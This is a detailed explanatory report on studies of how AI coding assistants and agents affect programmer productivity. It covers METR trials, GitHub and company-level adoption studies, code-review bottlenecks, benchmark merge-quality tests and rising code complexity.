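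| What the researcher counts | By hand | With three agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from starting a task to finishing it | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 8% longer |
| Time until all three tasks are done | 180 minutes | 80 minutes | 56% shorter |
| Programmer's working time on the three tasks | 180 minutes | 45 minutes | 75% shorter |

All three rows describe the same afternoon. The programmer also has 35 free minutes while the agents run. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on an unrelated task during such gaps, and told METR they then found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

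Assistants also change which tasks people choose to do. METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. For example, a researcher might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work, at the usual speed, and the other 4 hours having an agent build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even though the usual work went no faster. If the website is merely nice to have, the gain in value is small.

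METR thinks this kind of substitution explains why respondents to its survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value, though it had expected a wider gap. Substitution also affects trials. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they attempted different types of task when using agents, ones that suited AI. Others said that the same task produced a different result, for instance with more tests or documentation, so the times being compared may be for different work.

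The amount of code is an even less direct measure of productivity. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used a standard economic model to estimate what this implies for the productivity of researchers, who also do work other than coding. In the simplest version of the model, people keep spending the same share of their time on code. If that share is one third, 8 times as much code makes a researcher 8^(1/3) = 2 times as productive. Kwa concludes that the figure at Anthropic is plausibly somewhat above 2. The estimate depends heavily on the share of time spent on coding and on how far extra code can make up for a lack of other work.

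Studies across the literature also measure productivity in different ways. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on assistants and developers' productivity. They counted 187 markers, their term for anything researchers use as a sign of productivity or a related outcome, from merged pull requests to feelings of stress. A typical study used five. Researchers measured even the time to complete a task in different ways, using clocks, developers' percentage estimates, rating scales or interview remarks.

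Results based on developers' perceptions were favourable more often than results from objective measures. Of the 90 perception results, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of the 77 objective ones. That fits the maintainers' mistake, but it doesn't show how much people overestimate. Wittig and colleagues counted only the direction of each result, so a saving of 2% counts as much as one of 50%. Many of the results also concern different outcomes, and one paper may have supplied several results, which is why the reviewers call their statistical tests exploratory.

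The questionnaires may explain part of the difference. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or become slower, and the answer doesn't show which. Researchers also seldom discuss other factors that could have influenced a result. In 27 studies that set out to measure productivity, Wittig and colleagues found 44 such factors, such as a developer's experience or the complexity of the task. Becker and colleagues' paper was the only one to discuss 21 of them, and 12 of the studies discussed none.

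Satisfaction is a particularly poor substitute for time saved. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,989 survey responses from developers at the bank BNY Mellon about their satisfaction with GitHub Copilot and the time it saved them. Some 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The two answers had a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite reporting that they saved about half an hour a week at most, while over 100 reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

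The savings at BNY are estimates too, because the researchers couldn't get reliable usage data for all the engineers. The highest answer available was "2+ hours per week", so a developer who saved two hours and one who saved twenty would have given the same answer. But that limit can't explain why 60% reported saving less than an hour, which is far below the threefold speed-up in METR's survey, where half of the respondents regularly used the agent Claude Code.

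Chen and colleagues also interviewed 11 people at the bank about what productivity should include. They drew six factors from the interviews: how quickly developers complete tasks, how easily colleagues can review the code, whether developers can manage without interrupting a colleague, how much frustration and mental effort the tool causes, the developers' technical expertise, and their sense of owning the work. An assistant could speed up task completion within a week and erode expertise over several years, and a trial that lasts a few months would record only the faster completion.

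### Comparing one model with another

Trials that include a group working without AI also become more expensive as assistants improve. If developers are paid $50 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without costs researchers $100 with AI and $1,000 without. METR has considered several alternatives, including short, intensive experiments with higher pay. Another is to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, so that developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would then have even more reason to refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR's *Notes* also describe an attempt to use records of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by its staff to estimate an upper limit on the gains, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

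Another option is to set everyone the same task. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on new data. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 / 4.4).

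This design avoids several problems in the earlier trials. Participants can't withhold the tasks that AI would help with most, or switch to work that suits AI better. The script's running time is a common measure of success, so nobody has to judge their own productivity. Since everyone gets an AI model, people who refuse to work without one can still take part.

The pilot found that people with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, but it had no group without AI, so it didn't measure the speed-up over working by hand. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast on this task as people without AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the speed-up with Fable 5 would be 1.8 times, and if Opus 4.6 slowed people down, it would be less than 1.8 times.

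The 1.8 figure also describes how quickly people reached a given result, not how much faster their scripts ran. Once someone has made the obvious improvements, several more hours of work may speed up a script very little. The choice of task matters too, because a script's running time is easy to measure, which suits agents. A better model might save much less time on work without such a score.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a low-cost way to keep comparing work done with AI to unaided work. Programmers would repeat a fixed set of perhaps 50 tasks with each new model, at about $10,000 per round if each task takes an hour with AI. The time without AI would be an estimate, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code). The measured speed-up would therefore again depend on a belief about how long the work takes by hand. If the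 interpreter would really take 40 hours, every speed-up calculated from that estimate would be twice as large as it should be, however carefully researchers timed the work with AI. Comparisons between models would still be valid, because the error would affect them all equally.

To measure the whole effect, researchers still need some people to do the same tasks without AI. The Stanford trial at the Indian IT company has such a group and also compares different Claude models. Its results could therefore show how much of the gain comes from having an assistant and how much comes from having a better one, at least for tasks that take an afternoon or less.

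## How far extra code becomes released software

Programmers who write code twice as fast don't necessarily release twice as much software, because someone still has to decide what to build, review each change, combine it with other changes and publish the result. Two large studies from 2026 followed the extra code through these stages. In one, developers on GitHub made nearly three times as many commits with autocomplete and agents combined, but published only about 30% more releases. In the other, commits rose by a fifth at companies that adopted coding agents, with no measurable increase in completed work.

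### Adopters and their matches

For the GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues combined public records with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot use. They dated each developer's first use of autocomplete from the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool. For Claude Code, they used the developer's first commit to a file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. For Codex, they used the first pull request from a branch whose name began with "codex/".

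They then paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools, using that developer's activity from the same time of year, one year earlier. Both had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. A match from the same year could have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. Developers who avoided AI in 2025 might also have been less active in general, which would have exaggerated the effect.

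The effect is the adopter's growth minus the match's, with each developer's growth measured against their own average before adoption. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 while the match goes from 4 to 5, the estimate is 9/4 − 5/4 = 1, or 100%. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people are unusually active while they try out a new tool. In their first week with an agent, developers' own commits were 259% above the level the comparison predicted.

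### From lines of code to releases

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a release. The table shows the estimated change in a developer's weekly output. The last column is the sum of the three tools' unrounded estimates.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
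| Files edited | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues put the cumulative increase in commits at about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when synchronous agents are added, and 180% with all three generations of tools. The 180% total does not describe any actual group of developers, because the study did not follow the same people through all three generations. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022, and the agent users adopted agents in 2025.

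Asynchronous agents are the exception to the steady decline, since they increased the number of pull requests more than the number of commits. They open pull requests themselves, so they add directly to output at that stage. They can't publish releases, so the table has no estimate for their effect on releases.

Wordy code could explain much of the 17-fold increase in lines, but it can't explain the rise in commits. Splitting work into smaller commits can't explain that rise either, because the average commit did not shrink.

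Some of the drop in gains between commits and releases may reflect a change in who is in the sample. The method divides by each developer's earlier average, so it leaves out anyone whose earlier average was zero. The commit analysis includes 17,346 adopters of Claude Code, but the release analysis includes only 2,800. People who were already working on software with regular releases are probably more active than the rest, and more active developers gained less from AI at every stage of its development. For example, synchronous agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

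Demirer and colleagues' count of releases also misses some kinds of progress. For each week, they count how many of the projects a developer had recently worked on published at least one release, so a team that puts twice as many corrections into its monthly release shows no increase. The 30% is a rise in how often projects release software, and each release may give users more or less than before.

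The estimates also vary by agent. Adopters of Claude Code worked on projects that released 29% more often, while the estimates for Codex and Copilot's synchronous agent were close to zero. As Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, people who chose Claude Code may have been more skilled to begin with.

### Checks against bias

To see how much of the gain might come from people adopting a tool just as a busy project begins, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Commits surged after people adopted either one, but the surge soon faded. The researchers found no lasting effect of GitHub Pro, while commits stayed 23% higher after people adopted Docker. Docker may really make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% gain for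 synchronous agents would remain.

The timing also suggests that the tools caused the gain. Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, that November. Early users of autocomplete in 2022 saw no such rise, and the model behind their tool did not change during the period. The 36% estimate for autocomplete is also compatible with the company trials' estimate of 26%, which is imprecise.

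This method misses most work in private repositories. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that public traces identified only 24% of users of its asynchronous agent. Those users did 73% of their work with the agent in public, so the researchers could see most of what their sample did, but the other 76% may work differently.

Even after these checks, anything else that made developers more active in 2025 than in 2024 still counts as an effect of AI, because the matches come from the year before. The matches had also been on GitHub since before 2020, while adopters could have joined later. Two of the three researchers, Demirer and Musolff, are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though the modest result for releases does little to promote Copilot.

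### A model of the production stages

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort at the new stage. To make a pull request, for example, a developer needs commits and also has to put them together and check them. Let *x* be the output of the previous stage and *e* the effort at this one, both relative to their level before AI, so that each starts at 1. The output of the stage is then

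*y* = [*w*·*x*^ρ + (1 − *w*)·*e*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the stage depends on what comes into it. If *w* is 0.75, the first 1% increase in *x* raises *y* by about 0.75%. The other parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25. At that value, a team minimizing its costs would use only about 2.5% more code per hour of human effort if code became 10% cheaper relative to effort. If σ were zero, the two inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions.

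An example with equal weights (*w* = 0.5) shows what an elasticity of 0.25 implies. These weights are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The elasticity makes ρ equal to −3. If AI multiplies the incoming work by 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, then

*y* = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5 × 1]^(−1/3) = 0.5228^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24.

A 2.8-fold increase in input raises output by 24%. If the input grew without limit, the first term would vanish and *y* would approach 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so the stage can produce at most 26% more unless people put more effort into it. If they doubled their effort while the input grew 2.8-fold, output would rise by 127%.

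The best-fitting weight is about 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage from 26% to 59%. Demirer and colleagues found both parameters by fitting the model to the autocomplete results, since autocomplete directly helps only with the first stage, writing lines. The calculation starts from the measured 228% rise in lines and applies the formula five times.

| Stage | Measured effect of autocomplete | Effect calculated with *w* = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 |
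|---|---|---|
| Files edited | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

The model's close fit is not strong evidence for it, because it has two adjustable parameters and only five results to match. The model also assumes that every stage has the same weight and elasticity, and that developers don't spend the time they save on writing code on reviewing it. Demirer and colleagues call the parameters suggestive. The 0.25 figure comes from a 2022 autocomplete tool, though commentators quote it as a property of AI in general.

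Synchronous agents exceeded the limit that would apply if they only produced more lines of code. Under the fitted model, files edited could then rise by at most 59%, but the measured rise was 187%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help directly with later stages, for instance by making coherent edits across several files and summarizing changes for a reviewer.

In this model, help at a later stage increases releases much more. With the fitted parameters, doubling the number of lines raises releases by 8%, because the gain shrinks at each of five stages. Doubling the number of pull requests raises releases by 25%. A tool that made reviewing or releasing software modestly faster could therefore do more for users than another large improvement in writing code.

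### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026, though the growth began in 2024, before agents were common. The number of new apps on Google Play fell for years, to 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

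Use of new apps did not keep pace with their number. Demirer and colleagues measured the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, counting ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. The totals were flat on both phone stores and fell on Chrome, where they were already falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

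The extra apps may be poor, or there may be too many for people to discover, and the data don't show which. Either way, we can infer little from the result about software that people already use, because a count of new apps leaves out programs that companies write for their own staff and corrections to existing apps. Ratings also miss some of the value of small projects, because an app that one sports club uses every week may never get ten ratings.

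### What happened at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines professional programmers inside companies. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, and include code on GitHub, tasks in the issue tracker Jira, calendars and the use of AI tools. A November update covers 655 companies and runs to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

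Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, comparing companies that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet done so or never did. They argue that without the tools these companies would have followed similar paths, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. But companies chose when to start the process, and a well-run engineering department might both start early and improve faster.

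Autocomplete and chat assistants had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. With agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which are individual work items such as the report about 29 February. A company normally marks an issue as resolved once the code is in use. They also counted completed epics, Jira's name for whole features or projects. Both measures rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

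Companies might have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton checked this with a machine-learning model that predicts how long an engineer would need to resolve an issue. The average predicted time did not change.

The data still fit a 10% increase in completed work, about half the increase in commits, so news reports go too far when they summarize the results as more code but no more software. Comparing the 12% with the 30% rise in lines of code exaggerates the gap, because wordy code inflates line counts more than it inflates the other measures.

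Teams that used AI heavily did complete more work in an earlier comparison by Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics. The 2025 comparison covered over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, while review took 91% longer. Those teams may have been more productive even without AI, so the 21% is weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's estimate, but the gap between code and completed work is similar.

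### Waiting for review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of pull requests for revision. The French report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* puts the increase in review time at 49%. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the study, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled although pull requests did not get larger. Larger changes therefore can't explain the extra revisions, but poorer first drafts may.

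A shortage of reviewers can limit the gain from extra code. Suppose a team's only reviewer has time for 10 reviews a week, and its programmers submit 9 pull requests a week. If agents raise submissions to 11, an increase of 22%, the reviewer can approve only 10. Completed work rises by 11%, and the queue grows by one pull request a week.

If one in five pull requests now needs a second review, the 10 reviews cover only 8.3 pull requests (10/1.2), fewer than before the agents arrived. Real teams can respond by training more reviewers or submitting less, but some do get stuck this way. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague had the authority to approve changes, and that colleague could look at the junior's work about once a week.

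Review time is hard to interpret, though, because it usually includes time when nobody is looking at the code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects, found that accepted pull requests from Copilot's agent took 17.2 hours to get through review, compared with 3.9 hours for those from people. Pull requests from Codex got through about ten times faster than people's. These differences may reflect who uses each agent and how carefully anyone reads the code, as well as the code's quality.

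The delays at Chen and Stratton's companies may have other causes. Pipeline Mag says some companies may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would lengthen review even if the code had not changed. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study, suggests that engineers may be spending the saved time on testing or old problems in the code, and that companies have been using AI for low-risk work instead of important features. It also lists requirements, design decisions, code review, testing and coordination between teams as stages that may hold up delivery. Review is probably part of the explanation, since revisions and comments rose, but Chen and Stratton's design can't show how much of the missing output it accounts for.

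### Employment

If fewer engineers can now do the same work, companies could employ fewer people instead of producing more software. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after companies adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers, counted by activity on Jellyfish.

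The second figure is compatible with a serious loss of jobs. If a company with 1,000 staff and 200 engineers dismissed 20 of the engineers, its engineering staff would fall by 10% and its total staff by only 2%, and both changes would be within the limits. The study does rule out the mass replacement of engineers, on average across these companies and over this period.

In the United States as a whole, software output per developer has also kept growing. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, divided the country's software output, adjusted for price changes, by its number of software developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew even faster, so the number of developers also rose. As TPRI acknowledges, three years are too few to attribute the change to AI. Any error in the price adjustment would also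 directly distort the growth figures.

### Why 180% and 20% can both be right

The two studies give very different figures for commits, partly because Demirer and colleagues' 180% includes autocomplete. Their estimates for agents alone add up to about 143%, which is the figure to compare with Chen and Stratton's 20%.

Chen and Stratton measure the effect on a whole company from the date it adopts a tool, whether or not each engineer uses it. In an earlier analysis, they took that date to be the start of the company's business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If half of a company's engineers start using an agent and make 40% more commits, the company's total rises by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues include only people who demonstrably used the tool. Chen and Stratton say this difference probably explains why their own estimates are lower than those of other studies.

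The measured gain also depends on how it is averaged. If AI takes one developer from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 40 to 48, the individual gains are 100% and 20%, and their average is 60%. The two developers' combined output rises from 42 to 52, an increase of 24%. Demirer and colleagues average the individual percentages, which were by far the largest among the least active developers. For the most active quarter, who made about 20 commits a week, the gains from the two kinds of agent add up to roughly 69%. Full-time engineers are probably more like that group than like someone who commits once a fortnight.

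Some of the remaining difference probably arises because many public repositories are small or new, whereas companies often maintain systems more than ten years old. People on GitHub also choose when to adopt a tool, often because they want to build something with it. A company's purchase is less closely tied to any one engineer's plans, so Chen and Stratton's estimates should be less biased by the timing of adoption.

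The studies agree much more closely on finished work. Synchronous agents raised releases by about 20% among their users. If half of a company's engineers used them and had the same gain, its output would rise by about 10%, which is within Chen and Stratton's 12% limit. The comparison is rough because releases and resolved issues are different units, but the two results could both be true.

### If AI reviews the code as well

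All of these limits depend on people doing the later stages by hand. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as tools take over more of those stages, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports the same expectation. Review is the obvious candidate for automation, since an AI reviewer can comment within minutes and has no queue of other work.

The best evidence so far comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software business whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

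The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to developers' use of AI. The gain when developers adopted AI was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. This supports the idea that new code explains some of the difference between the two larger studies.

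The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also made up a growing share of the total. Neither fact shows that the extra code was worth having, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company handled the extra work mainly by automating reviews. AI reviewed 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% by the end, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

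This company merged far more code despite the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton describe. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. These are coarse signs of quality, and a lenient reviewer can keep the merge rate high by approving everything. The study by He and colleagues also lacked issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the company completed more of the work its customers wanted, the measure on which Chen and Stratton found no significant gain. In the view of He and colleagues, the company is close to a best case for AI.

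Jellyfish has published a more favorable result from its own staff, but the evidence is much weaker. Over 53 days in early 2026, 18 developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot averaged 38.2 pull requests each, while 54 who didn't use it averaged 18.4. The users' pull requests were on average less than a fifth the size of the non-users', so they may have produced less code in total. Jellyfish concedes that the two groups may have differed from the start.

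Colleagues who review each other's changes also learn how the rest of the program works, so even a perfect automated reviewer would only partly replace human review. At the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of changes now enter the codebase without any recorded human review.

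## What assistants do to the quality of code

An AI assistant can write code that passes every test but that a project's maintainers would still refuse. Code also became more complex in open-source projects that adopted Cursor or autonomous agents, and in some cases it stayed more complex long after the extra output had faded. These problems come partly from the models and partly from people adding code faster than they check and simplify it.

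### Four meanings of quality

Suppose an agent adds a search box for past bookings to the travel app. If the box finds the right bookings, the code behaves correctly, but it may still be insecure. If it pastes whatever the traveller types straight into a database command, an attacker can type a command of their own and read other people's bookings. If the agent copied the search code from another page instead of reusing it, programmers will have to make every later correction twice. A maintainer may also refuse the change simply because it ignores the project's conventions.

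| Meaning of quality | Usual measure | Main weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Automatic tests | Tests cover only the cases someone thought of |
| Security | Scanning tools, expert review, attempted attacks | Finding no hole doesn't prove there is none |
| Ease of later change | Complexity, duplicated code, static-analysis warnings | These only approximate how hard the code is to change |
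| Acceptability | Whether a maintainer would merge it | Maintainers' judgments vary |

Static analysis means examining code without running it. SonarQube, a widely used tool for this, flags likely faults and calculates cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Each condition or loop adds one point, plus another for each condition or loop it is nested inside. Three conditions in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A project's total can rise because its code has become more tangled or just because there is more of it.

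### From passing tests to acceptable code

For years the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automatic tests check whether it works. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

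The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expresses the agents' results as a share of that 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't fix the reported problem, or broke something else that the tests didn't cover. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 wrote fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor style or structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly reduced that kind of fault. This fits a 2025 Stack Overflow survey that Vella and Blincoe cite, in which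 most developers were frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

The agents had a single attempt, whereas people normally revise a patch after a colleague's comments. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. But the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which made the agents look better.

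Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests newer models on the same question, whether a patch is good enough to merge. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it left the standards to more than 20 open-source developers. They built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, graders use hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

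FrontierCode's instructions are deliberately incomplete. Cognition contrasts them with those for a task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which even specify that the program must treat 1 and True as equal. A FrontierCode task might describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part, like the second form in the travel app. A good contributor would look for the second bug and fix both.

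In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting than Fable. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's own October results, at 45.5%.

A patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The average score is therefore not the percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge. If one patch fails a blocking criterion and another meets criteria worth 80% of the marks, the average is 40%, although half of the patches passed every blocking criterion. If all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of Fable's patches passed every blocking criterion, and the real share is probably higher.

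The tasks are also harder than most everyday changes. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on that version. Some cheaper models' scores dropped much further. Kimi K3's, for example, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so a team that chooses a model by its results on easier tests may get worse results than it expects on larger changes.

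Paying for more computation does not always produce a better patch. Franzen reports that Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task at its maximum effort setting but scored lower than it did at a cheaper setting. At an even lower setting, Fable nearly matched Opus 5.5's best score for $6.72 a task, about half what Opus cost.

People would probably not score 100% either. When Cognition and its maintainers checked the tasks, they often found unusual cases that the reference solutions taken from the projects handled badly. In 80% of tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

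### Projects that adopted Cursor or agents

A benchmark leaves out the programmer, who may improve an agent's code or merge it too quickly. Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University instead followed whole projects on GitHub. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor settings file, and matched the adopters with 1,380 other projects that used the same programming language and had been similarly active. It used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups month by month until August 2025. All the projects had at least ten stars, but half of the adopters had no more than three contributors.

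*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies nearly the same method to agents that open pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. It measures what happens when a project adds agents, not how agents compare with AI IDEs (an IDE is a code editor with built-in programming tools). There were traces of an earlier AI editor in 117 projects and none in the other 401.

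The table shows the average change after adoption, relative to matched projects. "n.s." means that the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Measure | Cursor (806 projects) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Agents added to an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly commits | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Monthly lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
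| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (n.s.) | +8% (n.s.) | −1% (n.s.) |

Code complexity rose substantially in all three groups, whether or not their output rose. Copied code was apparently not a major cause, since the share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly in any group.

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but after two months the gain was gone, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Projects that went straight to agents kept more of their gain. Their commits roughly doubled in the month of the first agent pull request, and six months later they were still adding many more lines than the comparison predicted. The complexity of their code also kept rising, from 21% above the prediction at adoption to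 about 49% above it five months later.

Projects that already used an AI editor had only a short rise in commits, and by the sixth month they made about 35% fewer than expected. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already gained most of the benefit of AI. But they were also much more popular, with 8,123 stars on average compared with 1,461, and popular projects may be slower to merge agents' work. Their comparison group contains only 73 projects. Their own complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so those pull requests can't explain the whole difference. The result for the 401 projects is more reliable, though the researchers warn that some differences across the study predate adoption.

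He and colleagues tested their result in several ways. The rise in complexity and warnings was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings had made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused it. The rise was smaller, but still present, in projects with at least ten commits a month. Some of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or a chat assistant, so the figures measure the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, not of using AI compared with using none.

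### How complexity slows later work

Suppose the function that checks dates in the travel app has three independent yes-or-no conditions: whether the year is a leap year, whether the traveller is a child, and whether the booking is for a ferry. Three conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and six give 64. A programmer who adds a seventh rule has to work out which of the 64 combinations it affects, and a mistake may appear only for a child on a ferry on 29 February. Well-organized code keeps the rules separate, so that changing one can't affect the others. Tangled code also slows an agent down, because the agent has to read more of the program before it can make a safe change.

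To estimate the size of this effect, He and colleagues related the lines a project added in one month to its complexity the month before. A busy month could raise both, so they used complexity from earlier months to isolate its influence. They also allowed for the size of the codebase. In their model, output changes in proportion to complexity raised to the power −0.718. Doubling the complexity therefore multiplies the next month's added lines by

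2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61,

a fall of 39%. (The text of the paper gives 64.5%, which doesn't follow from the coefficient in its own table.) For the 42% rise in complexity among Cursor projects, the factor is 1.42^(−0.718) ≈ 0.78, or 22% fewer lines.

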